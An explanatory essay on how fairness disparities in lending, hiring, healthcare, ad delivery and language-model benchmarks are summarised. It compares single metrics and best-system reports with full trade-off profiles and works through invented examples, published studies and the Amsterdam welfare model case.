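# Single-number fairness reports and full trade-off profiles: what is lost when disparities are summarised as one metric

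## What do a single-number fairness report and a trade-off profile each contain?

Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use statistical predictions to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a treatment or release before trial. Researchers in algorithmic fairness study whether such systems work differently for groups that differ in a demographic attribute, such as sex, race or age. They usually compute a rate for each group, such as the share of applicants who get a loan. A difference or ratio between the groups' rates is a disparity.

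A scalar fairness metric summarises the disparities in a single number. Best-system reporting gives only the system or setting that won under some selection rule. A trade-off profile lists many settings of a system, with the performance and disparities of each. Critics of the two shorter forms argue that they leave out information people need when choosing a system.

### One decision, two groups

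Suppose a bank must grant a loan (D = 1) or refuse it (D = 0) without knowing whether the applicant would repay (Y = 1) or default (Y = 0). *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) uses this example and notation. Each applicant falls into one of four combinations of D and Y, and the table of the four counts is called a confusion matrix. Here are invented counts for 100 "blue" and 100 "green" applicants.

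| | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, loan granted (true positive) | 48 | 20 |
| Would repay, loan refused (false negative) | 12 | 30 |
| Would default, loan granted (false positive) | 12 | 5 |
| Would default, loan refused (true negative) | 28 | 45 |

A real bank could fill in only the rows for granted loans. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) point out in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that nobody can measure whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so any rate that uses the refused rows depends on an estimate or an assumption. The numbers here are invented, so every row can be filled in and the rates calculated by division.

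| Rate | Meaning | Formula | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | share who would repay | P(Y = 1) | 60/100 = 0.60 | 50/100 = 0.50 |
| Selection rate | share who get a loan | P(D = 1) | 60/100 = 0.60 | 25/100 = 0.25 |
| True positive rate | share of repayers who get a loan | P(D = 1 given Y = 1) | 48/60 = 0.80 | 20/50 = 0.40 |
| False positive rate | share of defaulters who get a loan | P(D = 1 given Y = 0) | 12/40 = 0.30 | 5/50 = 0.10 |
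| False discovery rate | share of loans that go bad | P(Y = 0 given D = 1) | 12/60 = 0.20 | 5/25 = 0.20 |

"Positive" here means getting the loan. Some authors code default as the positive outcome, which swaps false positives and false negatives. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning, warns that this is a frequent source of confusion.

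Whether the bank treats the groups alike depends on the rate used, and Mitchell and colleagues connect that choice to a point of view. The false discovery rate sorts people by the decision they received, which is all the bank knows when it lends. By this measure the groups are equal, since one loan in five goes bad in each. The true and false positive rates sort people by whether they would repay, which is closer to an applicant's own view. The true positive rate differs between the groups, as a green applicant who would repay is half as likely to get a loan as a blue applicant who would repay.

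The two answers differ because the base rates differ. In any group with base rate p, bad loans and good loans stand in the ratio FPR × (1 − p) to TPR × p, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. That ratio also equals FDR/(1 − FDR), where FDR is the false discovery rate. Rearranging gives an identity from Alexandra Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), written here with the false discovery rate:

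FPR = p/(1 − p) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × TPR

For blue applicants this is 1.5 × 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.30, and for green applicants 1 × 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10, as in the table. Two groups with the same false discovery rate but different base rates cannot also share both of the other rates, except in degenerate cases such as perfect prediction. Chouldechova derived this result for COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. In those data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

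### Three ways to get one number

The demographic parity difference is the gap in selection rates:

|P(D = 1 given blue) − P(D = 1 given green)| = |0.60 − 0.25| = 0.35

The gap in approval rates ignores whether applicants repay. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections to requiring that this gap be zero. First, a bank could meet the requirement by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. Second, when repayment rates differ between groups, even a perfect predictor would fail it. A bank that predicted repayment perfectly would lend to 60% of the blue applicants and 50% of the green ones, a gap of 0.10.

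Their own proposals bring repayment in. Equal opportunity asks that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in each group, so the equal opportunity difference is the gap in true positive rates:

|P(D = 1 given Y = 1, blue) − P(D = 1 given Y = 1, green)| = |0.80 − 0.40| = 0.40

Equalised odds is stricter and asks for equal false positive rates as well. The bank therefore has two gaps to report, 0.40 in true positive rates and |0.30 − 0.10| = 0.20 in false positive rates, and somebody has to combine them. Fairlearn, an open-source Python library for fairness measurement, takes the greater of the two by default:

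max(0.40, 0.20) = 0.40

Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti (2024), in *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them*, take the mean:

(0.40 + 0.20)/2 = 0.30

Both figures are called "equalised odds difference", so a reader cannot compare two published values without knowing which formula produced each. The same 200 decisions yield a disparity of 0.40, 0.35 or 0.30, or zero if the bank reports the gap in false discovery rates.

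### Utility, operating points and the frontier

Utility, which none of these figures measures, is how well a system does its task. Its simplest measure is accuracy, the share of correct decisions, which for the bank is (48 + 28 + 20 + 45)/200 = 0.705. Utility can also be measured in money. In one of their examples, Wilms and Heitz give the decision-maker 1 unit for each correct positive decision, −0.5 for each wrong one and nothing for a refusal. On that scale the bank earns 68 − 8.5 = 59.5 units, or about 0.30 per applicant. The choice of measure affects who gets a loan, because the bank should lend when the probability of repayment exceeds one half if it wants to maximise accuracy, but one third if it wants to maximise this payoff.

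That cut-off is a threshold, and the bank can move it. It can also set different thresholds for different groups, or retrain the model with a penalty on the gap. Each setting is an operating point, with its own utility and its own disparities. Suppose the bank tries four settings on a fresh set of applicants (again, the numbers are invented):

| Setting | Accuracy | Demographic parity difference |
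|---|---|---|
| K | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| L | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| M | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| N | 0.76 | 0.02 |

One operating point dominates another if it is no worse on every measure and better on at least one. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, write this out for exactly the pair of measures in the table. Setting f dominates setting f′ if

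Acc(f) > Acc(f′) and gap(f) ≤ gap(f′), or Acc(f) ≥ Acc(f′) and gap(f) < gap(f′)

L dominates M because it is more accurate and has a smaller gap. This is the only pair in which one point dominates the other. Going from K to L to N, the bank loses accuracy and narrows the gap at every step. The Pareto frontier is the set of points that no other point dominates, which here are K, L and N.

Strictly, that is the frontier of the four tested settings. Similarly, an evaluator with nine trained models can find only the best trade-offs among those nine. The full Pareto frontier contains the best trade-offs that any decision rule can achieve, so it depends on which rules one chooses to allow. Sakata and Fukuchi allow every possible rule that maps an applicant's features and group to a decision. Wilms and Heitz also allow every possible rule, but note that the law may forbid using group membership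 in practice.

Which settings are on the frontier also depends on the utility measure. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) tests nine strengths of a fairness penalty on FLCHAIN, a survival-prediction dataset. Fairness there means similar predictions for similar people, not a gap between groups. Three of the nine settings were on the frontier when the utility measure was the C-index, which scores how well a model ranks people by risk. Only one was on the frontier when the measure was the integrated Brier score, which penalises errors in the predicted survival probabilities.

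### Three reports on the same four settings

If the bank runs setting L, a scalar report consists of the line "demographic parity difference: 0.10". This gives the size of one gap but leaves out the accuracy and the fact that the bank could have cut the gap to 0.02.

Best-system reporting names only the winning setting, which depends on the selection rule. K wins on accuracy, N wins on the smallest gap, and L wins if the rule is "most accurate setting with a gap of at most 0.10". M cannot win under any rule that rewards accuracy and penalises the gap, because L beats it on both, so naming a winner does at least screen out settings that another setting beats on both measures. A reader who sees only the winner cannot tell how close the others came.

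A trade-off profile lists K, L and N with both coordinates, and perhaps M for completeness. The reader can use these to work out how much accuracy is lost for each point by which the gap narrows. Moving from K to L lowers accuracy by 3 percentage points and narrows the gap by 10, a loss of 0.3 points of accuracy per point of gap. Moving from L to N lowers accuracy by 7 points and narrows the gap by 8, a loss of almost 0.9 per point. Somebody who thinks the first exchange is obviously worthwhile may well reject the second. The profile doesn't recommend a setting, so the bank still has to choose one.

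### The argument for the full profile

In *A Multi-Objective Evaluation Framework for Analyzing Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs*, published in the biomedical imaging journal MELBA, Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2025) observe that earlier work typically reduces fairness to a scalar metric or reports the best-performing system. They write that "such simplifications may create ambiguity on the relationship between different demographic attributes", and they want evaluators to analyse the full spectrum of trade-offs instead. They worry that a developer who evens out a model's treatment of men and women can unintentionally change how well it performs across other groups. Glaucoma, for example, is more common among Black patients, and within that group more common among men, yet data from Black patients are scarce. If the report on a glaucoma screening model covered only the gap between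 the sexes, a hospital could not use it to check for disparities by race.

The argument bundles together three claims, and any one of them could be true without the others:

1. A scalar metric or a named winner discards information about how utility and the various disparities move together.
2. The discarded information matters to the people who have to choose or approve a system.
3. A frontier restores what was lost.

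Reducing a trade-off profile to one number loses information almost by definition, since nobody can reconstruct four pairs of numbers from one. But we need evidence to know how much is lost in real systems. If every setting of a model had nearly the same accuracy and nearly the same gaps, one figure would be enough.

Whether the loss matters depends on the decision. A bank under a fixed rule that caps the gap at 0.10 needs to find L and can ignore N. A regulator who is still deciding where to set the cap needs to know how much utility would be lost with each tighter cap. Özbulak and colleagues write for people in the regulator's position, who want acceptable results on race, gender and age at once and have not yet settled how much of one to give up for another. A gap reported without its utility can also be badly misleading. In their glaucoma experiment, one setting had no measured gap between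 the sexes but an accuracy of 0.54, on a dataset in which 53% of the cases had the disease, so calling everyone ill would have done about as well.

The claim that a frontier restores the loss looks the most exposed of the three. Some systems offer no frontier to publish. Özbulak and colleagues distinguish tunable systems from "black-box" ones that return only a yes or no, and a hospital that buys the latter gets a single operating point. Even where the settings are adjustable, a frontier carries information only about the measures on its axes. Suppose that blue and green stand for the two sexes, and that the bank now also measures the gap in selection rates between younger and older applicants:

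| Setting | Accuracy | Gap by sex | Gap by age |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| L | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| M | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| N | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

Once the gap by age is included, L no longer dominates M, because M's gap by age is much smaller. An evaluator who drew the frontier from accuracy and the gap by sex alone would have discarded M, though a bank concerned about age disparities might have liked it best. To see how the gaps for two attributes trade off against each other, the evaluator has to include both as axes. But with all three measures included, all four settings lie on the frontier, so dominance no longer rules any of them out.

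## What does one disparity number leave out?

Even with a single demographic attribute, an evaluator makes several choices when reducing a table of rates to one figure, and each choice discards information. The loan example had only two groups and two possible decisions, but systems that sort people into many classes produce much larger tables. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in *Fair Enough*, test models that guess a person's profession from a short biography. With 28 professions and four demographic groups, the true positive rates alone fill 112 cells. They print part of this table for two models and ask which is fairer. Each model does better in some cells and worse in others, so the answer depends on how one combines the cells.

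### From a table of rates to one figure

Han and colleagues break the calculation into steps. The evaluator first chooses whether to use each group's score (the rate itself), its gap (the absolute distance between the rate and the average over groups) or its ratio (the rate divided by that average). The evaluator then uses one formula to combine the groups within each class, which gives one figure per profession, and another to combine the classes.

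Most of the formulas in use are versions of the generalised mean. For positive numbers v₁ to vₙ and an exponent r, it is

M_r(v₁, …, vₙ) = [(v₁^r + … + vₙ^r)/n]^(1/r)

With r = 1, the power mean is the ordinary average, and a gap of 0.10 counts twice as much as a gap of 0.05. With r = 2, the quadratic mean, the gaps are squared, so one large gap can outweigh several small ones. As r goes to infinity, the result approaches the largest gap. Scores need negative exponents because low scores are the bad ones, and as r goes to −∞ the result approaches the lowest score. A public competition on detecting toxic comments used r = −5, which gives extra weight to badly served groups without disregarding the rest.

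Suppose two models have these gaps in three professions (the figures are invented):

| | Nurses | Surgeons | Lawyers | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model F | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.107 | 0.18 |
| Model G | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Model F is fairer on the ordinary average, and model G is fairer on the other two. Somebody who picks r = 1 accepts that small gaps for nurses and surgeons can make up for a large one for lawyers. Somebody who picks r = infinity would prefer model G even if model F had no gap at all for nurses and surgeons.

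The generalised mean never falls as r rises, so a disparity reported as a quadratic mean is never smaller than the arithmetic mean of the same gaps, and is usually larger. Han and colleagues ask researchers to state the number of people in each group and class, the rate, the unit and both formulas, and to justify each formula. Readers could then tell whether two published figures are comparable, though they still couldn't recover the 112 rates.

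### Three systems with the same gap

A single disparity number leaves out a lot even in the simplest case, with two groups and one class that matters. Here are three invented systems. The miss rate is one minus the true positive rate, and both ratios divide the lower rate by the higher one.

| System | True positive rate, group A | True positive rate, group B | Gap | Ratio of true positive rates | Ratio of miss rates |
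|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| V | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| W | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.50 |

All three systems have a gap of 0.10, or 0.05 if the gap is measured from the average of the two groups, as in *Fair Enough*. But system V misses half of the qualified people in group B, while system U misses only a fifth, so anyone in group B would rather face U. System W has the same rates as U with the groups swapped, which matters a great deal if group B is the one that lenders used to turn away. Keeping the sign of the difference would separate U from W and still give a single number. Reporting the lowest score would separate V (0.50) from the other two (0.80), but would not separate U from W.

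The ratio of true positive rates does distinguish V from U, and it makes V look less fair. The ratio of miss rates reverses that order, even though the decisions are the same. System U misses group B twice as often as group A, and V only 1.25 times as often, so V now looks like the fairest of the three systems. An evaluator who borrowed the 0.8 cut-off from the "80% rule" for disparate impact would pass all three systems on true positive rates but only V on miss rates. The gap between the groups is the same size for hits and misses, but it doesn't show how high or low the rates are.

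### Levelling down

A developer could reduce the gap in system U to zero either by accepting more of the qualified people in group B or by rejecting more of the qualified people in group A until both rates were 0.80. The second way is levelling down, because group A loses and nobody in group B gains.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that many fairness methods in machine learning level down. The methods aim to shrink a gap between groups while keeping as much accuracy as possible, and they often do so by making results worse for the better-served group, or for everyone. The three authors consider possible justifications for levelling down, but find that researchers do not do the measurement and reporting needed to justify it. They propose setting a minimum rate for every group instead. For example, a hospital might require a screening model to find at least 85% of the sick patients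 in each group. A developer can't meet that requirement for one group by making the model worse for the others.

Philosophers have long raised the same objection to egalitarianism, the view that equality is valuable in itself. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, retell a case from Harry Frankfurt in which ten people each need five units of a medicine to survive, but only forty units exist. If the medicine is divided equally, each person gets four units and all ten die, whereas eight could survive if they got five units each.

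Most egalitarians are pluralists, who value people's welfare as well as equality, so they can reply that levelling down improves things in one respect but makes them worse overall. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality*, doubts that this reply is enough, arguing that on one way of measuring how bad inequality is, the objection still forces pluralists to give inequality as little weight as possible. Other egalitarians hold that institutions owe people equal treatment, without claiming that equality makes the world better. On their view, a court might have a duty to equalise its error rates even if no defendant gained from it.

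Another reply still compares groups but doesn't aim for strict equality. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2023) treats equality as one pattern among several. Another is maximin, which makes the worst-off group as well off as possible and so gives no reason to harm the other group when doing so helps no one. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) combines equality with a baseline for each group, which also makes levelling down impossible. A developer with an unequal model could instead collect better data and leave the good results alone, but *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* argues that some inequalities persist in better data, so the developer may face the same choice again.

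Hertweck and colleagues question the link between group metrics and egalitarianism. Theories of justice usually concern what each individual should get. Real systems always fall short of this, and on their account a group metric tests whether the shortfalls affect some groups more than others. An evaluator therefore has to check both how far individuals are from what they should get and how the shortfalls are spread across groups. Levelling down spreads the shortfalls more evenly but moves individuals further from what they should get, and a gap between groups measures only how the shortfalls are spread.

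I find it hard to see how anyone could apply most of these replies to a bare gap.

 A pluralist needs to know how much group A lost, and a regulator with a minimum rate needs the rates themselves.

### A settlement that allowed levelling down

In 2022 Meta settled a case with the US Department of Justice over discrimination in the delivery of housing ads. The settlement uses a disparity measure called variance, which is different from statistical variance. It compares each group's share of an ad's impressions (the times the ad appears on a screen) with that group's share of all ad impressions among the eligible audience. The absolute differences are then added up and halved. If women receive 60% of an ad's impressions against a baseline of 50%, the variance is 10%. Meta has to keep this figure below set thresholds for a required proportion of housing ads, and does so by automatically adjusting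 the bids that decide who sees each ad.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, bought 36 pairs of identical ads and switched the adjustment on for one ad in each pair. In all 18 pairs that tested race, the disparity was above 10% without the adjustment and below 10% with it, so the adjustment worked by the settlement's measure. But across all 36 pairs, the adjusted ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching a thousand people rose by 12.02%. For a hair-product ad, both groups lost exposure in four of six pairs.

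The evidence on disparity is weaker than the evidence on reach. Meta does not publish the baseline for an ad, so Imana and colleagues estimated it from the average of the adjusted ads, which tends to make those ads look close to the baseline. The fall in reach doesn't depend on that estimate, but the four cases of levelling down come from a single ad.

The measure also counts impressions rather than people, so an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times would have a disparity of zero. Reducing the disparity did not require losing reach. When the researchers split an ad's budget between groups, they reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost.

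### What the impossibility results rule out

A report with one disparity also leaves out the others, and some disparities cannot all be zero at once. Chouldechova's identity implies this for yes-or-no decisions. When base rates differ between groups, decisions with equal false discovery rates across groups cannot also satisfy equalised odds, except in degenerate cases.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for risk scores between 0 and 1. They consider three conditions:

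- Calibration within groups: of the people in a group who receive a score of 0.7, 70% turn out positive, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: people who turn out positive have the same average score in each group.
- Balance for the negative class: people who turn out negative have the same average score in each group.

All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. The proof is short. Let y be the average score of the positives in a group and x the average score of the negatives. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate p, so p·y + (1 − p)·x = p, which rearranges to

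x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

If two groups share x and y but differ in p, the equation can hold for both only when y = 1 and x = 0, which means every positive has a score of 1 and every negative has a score of 0.

Neither theorem implies that an improvement on one metric must worsen another. Suppose the bank from the loan example gets better data on green applicants and retrains its model:

| Rate | Blue | Green before | Green after |
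|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| False positive rate | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| False discovery rate | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Selection rate | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The gap in true positive rates falls from 0.40 to 0.16, the gap in false positive rates from 0.20 to 0.14, and the gap in selection rates from 0.35 to 0.20. The false discovery rates stay equal, and accuracy rises from 0.705 to 0.75. The identity does impose a limit, however. If the bank keeps both false discovery rates at 0.20 and brings both true positive rates to 0.80, the false positive rates must be 0.30 and 0.20. The bank can then close the remaining gap of 0.10 only by changing a true positive rate or a false discovery rate.

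Philosophers disagree about which fairness condition to give up. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *Spanning in and Spacing out?*, defend replacing calibration with a condition they call Spanning, which avoids the conflict with equalised odds. Spanning requires that a group's base rate lie somewhere between the lowest and highest forecasts for that group. This is a weak requirement, because forecasts from 0.1 to 0.9 would meet it for almost any group. *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* compares algorithms with ordinary discrimination in the job market, and tentatively concludes that violating calibration is acceptable in some cases where base rates differ. A reader who sees only one disparity number cannot tell which condition the developer gave up.

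### When small groups inflate the number

So far the rates have been exact. In practice an evaluator estimates them from a sample, and the smaller the group, the more its estimate bounces around. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that the usual summaries mistake some of this noise for disparity. For the variance of the rates across K groups, the expected result is

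expected variance = true variance + (σ₁² + … + σ_K²)/K

where σₖ² is the sampling variance of group k's estimated rate. The second term cannot be negative, so the summary is too high on average. In simulations the authors found the same upward bias in every other summary they tried, including the difference between the best and worst group.

One of their scenarios has 100 groups of 50 people and a model that is right 80% of the time in every group, so the true variance between groups is zero. But each group's estimated accuracy has a sampling variance of 0.8 × 0.2/50 = 0.0032, which gives an expected standard deviation of almost 6 percentage points between groups. This sampling noise inflates the measured disparity and also distorts comparisons. With the same total number of people, a split into 40 languages will look more unequal than a split into 15 age bands even if the true disparities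 are the same.

The first correction subtracts an estimate of the noise term. Lum and colleagues show that this fails for uncertainty intervals from the bootstrap, a method that resamples the data many times to see how much a result varies. Each resample adds more noise, so their "double-corrected" estimator subtracts roughly twice as much. In simulations with truly equal groups, none of the uncorrected or singly corrected 95% intervals contained the right answer, while more than 99% of the double-corrected intervals did. When the groups were the same size but truly unequal, the right answer was in 15.4% of the uncorrected intervals, 67.6% of the singly corrected ones and 94.9% of the double-corrected ones.

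They also tried it on the Adult dataset, 1994 census records that researchers use to predict whether someone earns over $50,000. The smallest of the eight age bands held 0.1% of the test set, or about 15 people. Without the correction, true positive rates seemed to differ between racial groups and between age groups, because the intervals for those differences excluded zero. The double-corrected intervals included zero.

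That does not show that the model treats the groups equally. Fifteen people are too few to show much either way, and a real disparity in a small group could easily be missed. Dropping small groups from the analysis would be worse, as Lum and colleagues point out, because it leaves out people who may already be marginalised. Without group sizes or an interval, a reader cannot tell whether a single disparity reflects a large problem or a small sample.

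### Bias scores for language models

Language models often answer questions about people without making a yes-or-no decision about anyone, so evaluators test them with question sets. A popular one is BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for QA. In one of its questions, two people enter a lawyer's office, one with a new briefcase and the other in a wheelchair, and the model has to say who was unable to understand the discussion. The right answer is that there isn't enough information. Other questions supply the answer, to test whether the model follows a stereotype instead.

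Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 equate fairness with treating groups the same. A model can get full marks on such benchmarks by never treating groups differently. They argue that equal treatment is sometimes the wrong standard. For example, a synagogue in the United States may restrict its search for an executive director by religion, and a model that denies this is wrong about the law.

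One fairness benchmark has eight sets of 2,000 questions. In half of each set, the right answer distinguishes between groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. The first score, DiffAware, is the share of first-half questions a model answers correctly. The second, CtxtAware, is the number of those correct answers divided by that number plus the number of second-half questions where the model wrongly singles out a group. Reporting both scores shows errors that either one alone could hide. A model that answers the first half perfectly but also singles out a group in every second-half question gets 1 on DiffAware and 0.5 on CtxtAware.

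GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b had near-perfect scores of at least 0.95 on BBQ and on DiscrimEval, a benchmark about decisions such as loans and jobs. On the new scores, DiffAware and CtxtAware, they rarely got above 0.75, and guessing would give about 0.33. Instructions to be unbiased usually lowered DiffAware. One model correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but answered that they were not when prompted to be fair. Instructions to pay more attention to differences raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware.

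Wang and colleagues ran these tests in late 2024, on models that are now several generations old. The more capable models scored better on CtxtAware but no better on DiffAware, which is some reason to doubt that progress alone has fixed the problem. However, ten models is a small sample for identifying a trend.

The new scores also depend on contested values. Four of the eight sets test facts, such as which religious groups could more reasonably claim asylum. The other four test judgements, such as whether an occupation should make more effort to recruit an underrepresented group. Someone who opposes affirmative action would mark those answers differently. The authors therefore advise against averaging across the eight sets and let users pick the ones that fit their purpose.

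## What is hidden when there are several demographic attributes?

The disparities so far have been between people who differ in one attribute. But everyone has a sex, an age and an ethnic background at once. Two invented examples show what an evaluator can miss by looking at attributes separately or by averaging across them.

### Gaps that cancel out

A lender's applicants fall into four groups of equal size, with these selection rates:

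| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| White | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Both races | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The demographic parity difference is zero by sex and zero by race, because a high rate and a low rate cancel out in every row and column. The gap between the intersectional groups is 0.40, and a Black woman is less than half as likely to get a loan as a Black man.

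*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a more extreme case, in which a classifier accepts every Black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else. It still accepts half of each sex and half of each race. If half of the people in every group are qualified, it also satisfies equal opportunity for each attribute. This can happen without anyone intending it, and Kearns and colleagues found similar violations after applying standard machine learning methods to real data.

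A gap by sex or by race can understate the largest gap between intersectional groups but can't exceed it. The selection rate for all women, for example, is a weighted average of the rates for Black women and white women, so it lies between them. A large single-attribute gap therefore guarantees an intersectional gap at least as large, but a small one doesn't rule out a large intersectional gap.

Checking the intersections is the obvious remedy, but their number grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 groups. Nor can an auditor demand equal treatment for every conceivable group, since any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group made up of the people it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore have the auditor fix a family of groups in advance, using simple rules about demographic attributes. For each group g, the auditor then checks that

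(share of the population in g) × |selection rate in g − overall selection rate| ≤ γ

where γ is the tolerance. Each group in the table scores 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05. The weighting by size stops a handful of people from dominating the result, but small minorities pay for it. If a group makes up 1% of applicants and never gets a loan, it scores only 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.005, and an auditor with a tolerance of 0.01 would pass the lender.

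The paper also proves that finding the worst-treated group in a large family is computationally hard in the worst case. Ordinary learning algorithms can still search reasonably well. The paper uses them on a dataset about crime in American communities to train classifiers with roughly equal false positive rates across every group that a linear rule on 18 attributes can define.

### Gaps that trade places

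In the second example, three systems have the same accuracy and different gaps:

| System | Gap by sex | Gap by race | Mean gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Q | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| R | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The mean gap is the same for all three. R has the smallest largest gap, but P and Q tie on that measure, even though a bank that replaced Q with P would cut its sex gap from 0.12 to 0.02 and raise its race gap by 0.10. A report on sex alone would show a large improvement and a report of the mean would show no change, so readers need both gaps to see the trade-off.

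All three systems are on the frontier, so the evaluator still has to decide how much a point of disparity by sex matters compared with a point by race. Reporting both gaps can also miss a disparity, since the lender with the cancelling rates would report 0 for each.

### Three ways to encode attributes

What an evaluator can find depends on how the dataset records people's attributes. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, a benchmark for comparing fairness methods, distinguish three formats:

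- Binary: there are only two groups, usually an advantaged and a disadvantaged one.
- Categorical: there can be any number of groups, and each intersection can be a group of its own.
- Parallel: the evaluator measures each attribute separately and reports the largest violation.

They measure the violation as the largest relative deviation from the overall rate:

max over groups q of |rate in q / overall rate − 1|

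For the lender with the cancelling rates, the parallel format gives 0, while the categorical format with all four intersections gives |0.70/0.50 − 1| = 0.40. The binary result depends on how the evaluator splits the applicants into two groups. Comparing men with women gives 0. Comparing white men with everyone else gives rates of 0.30 and 0.57, which correctly shows that white men do badly. But it hides the fact that Black women do exactly as badly, because they are counted in the group with the higher average rate.

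The format also changes the measured disparity in real data. Defrance and colleagues trained a neural network on census records of more than 1.1 million people to predict who has public health insurance. For the same model, the demographic parity violation was 0.046 in the binary format, 0.17 in the parallel format and 0.48 in the intersectional format. The equal opportunity violations were 0.021, 0.22 and 0.31. Sampling noise inflates a maximum over many groups, as Lum and colleagues showed, but in a dataset this large it probably explains little of the increase.

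For the same limit on the equal opportunity violation, models also lost more predictive performance when the limit applied to intersections of attributes than when it applied to each attribute separately. However, a developer who wants to balance sex and race separately has few tools, because only two of the ten methods in the benchmark accept the parallel format, while nine accept categorical groups.

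### How often does helping one attribute harm another?

Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, tested 11 methods for improving fairness on five datasets, each with two protected attributes. They applied a method to one attribute and measured how the disparity on the other changed, using four types of model and three disparity metrics. On average, the disparity on the other attribute got worse in 57.5% of scenarios.

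That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because a method that moved the other attribute's disparity up or down at random would worsen it about half the time. The share of scenarios with a large and statistically significant deterioration is more informative. It averaged 29.1% and ranged from 1.7% for one method to 69.2% for another.

Reject option classification, one of the worst methods in this respect, shows how reducing one disparity can widen another. It changes the decisions in borderline cases, giving the good outcome to members of the disadvantaged group and the bad outcome to members of the advantaged group. Non-white men and white women are often borderline cases because each group has one advantaged and one disadvantaged attribute. If the developer corrects for sex, white women gain and non-white men lose, which widens the gap by race.

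This suggests that the exchange should be milder when the same people are disadvantaged on both attributes. Chen and colleagues did find fewer deteriorations where the two attributes were more positively correlated. But this is weak evidence, because they had only five datasets, with correlations from −0.07 to 0.10.

Treating both attributes together often avoided the problem. Reweighting, which gives some training examples more influence than others, reduced the largest gap between intersectional groups in 90% of scenarios, and accuracy fell by only 0.2% on average. Newer methods can also do less damage when they treat only one attribute. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, a 2025 comparison of such methods, reports that five of them had side effects of no more than 5% on the untreated attribute.

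Reducing a gap can still make some group worse off. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) tests seven methods on four groups formed from two attributes and finds a zero-sum pattern, in which some groups gain as others lose. Earlier research on image and language models found levelling down instead.

In language models, an average can hide the exchange. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three small models from 2023 and 2024 to avoid gender stereotypes, using gender questions from BBQ, then tested them on all nine of the benchmark's attributes. Overall accuracy improved for most attributes. But on ambiguous questions, where the right answer is that there isn't enough information, all three models got significantly worse for physical appearance, and accuracy also fell for sexual orientation and disability. These scores count wrong answers and don't compare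 how well a system serves two groups, so they show harm to attributes the training didn't target, but not a disparity in the sense used for the loans.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam had these problems with Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The main account is *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, in which the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports explains how it analysed the model with the city's cooperation. Lighthouse also covered it with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

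The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 and trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 features, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, and left out sex, nationality and age. It sent applications with a risk score above 0.56 to an investigator, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. A "positive" decision is therefore unfavourable to the applicant, and a false positive is an investigation of somebody whose application gave no reason to investigate.

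To spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly, the city chose to equalise the false positive share (the number of false positives divided by the number of people in the group). Officials rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it was about the model's efficiency and did not capture the effect on vulnerable groups.

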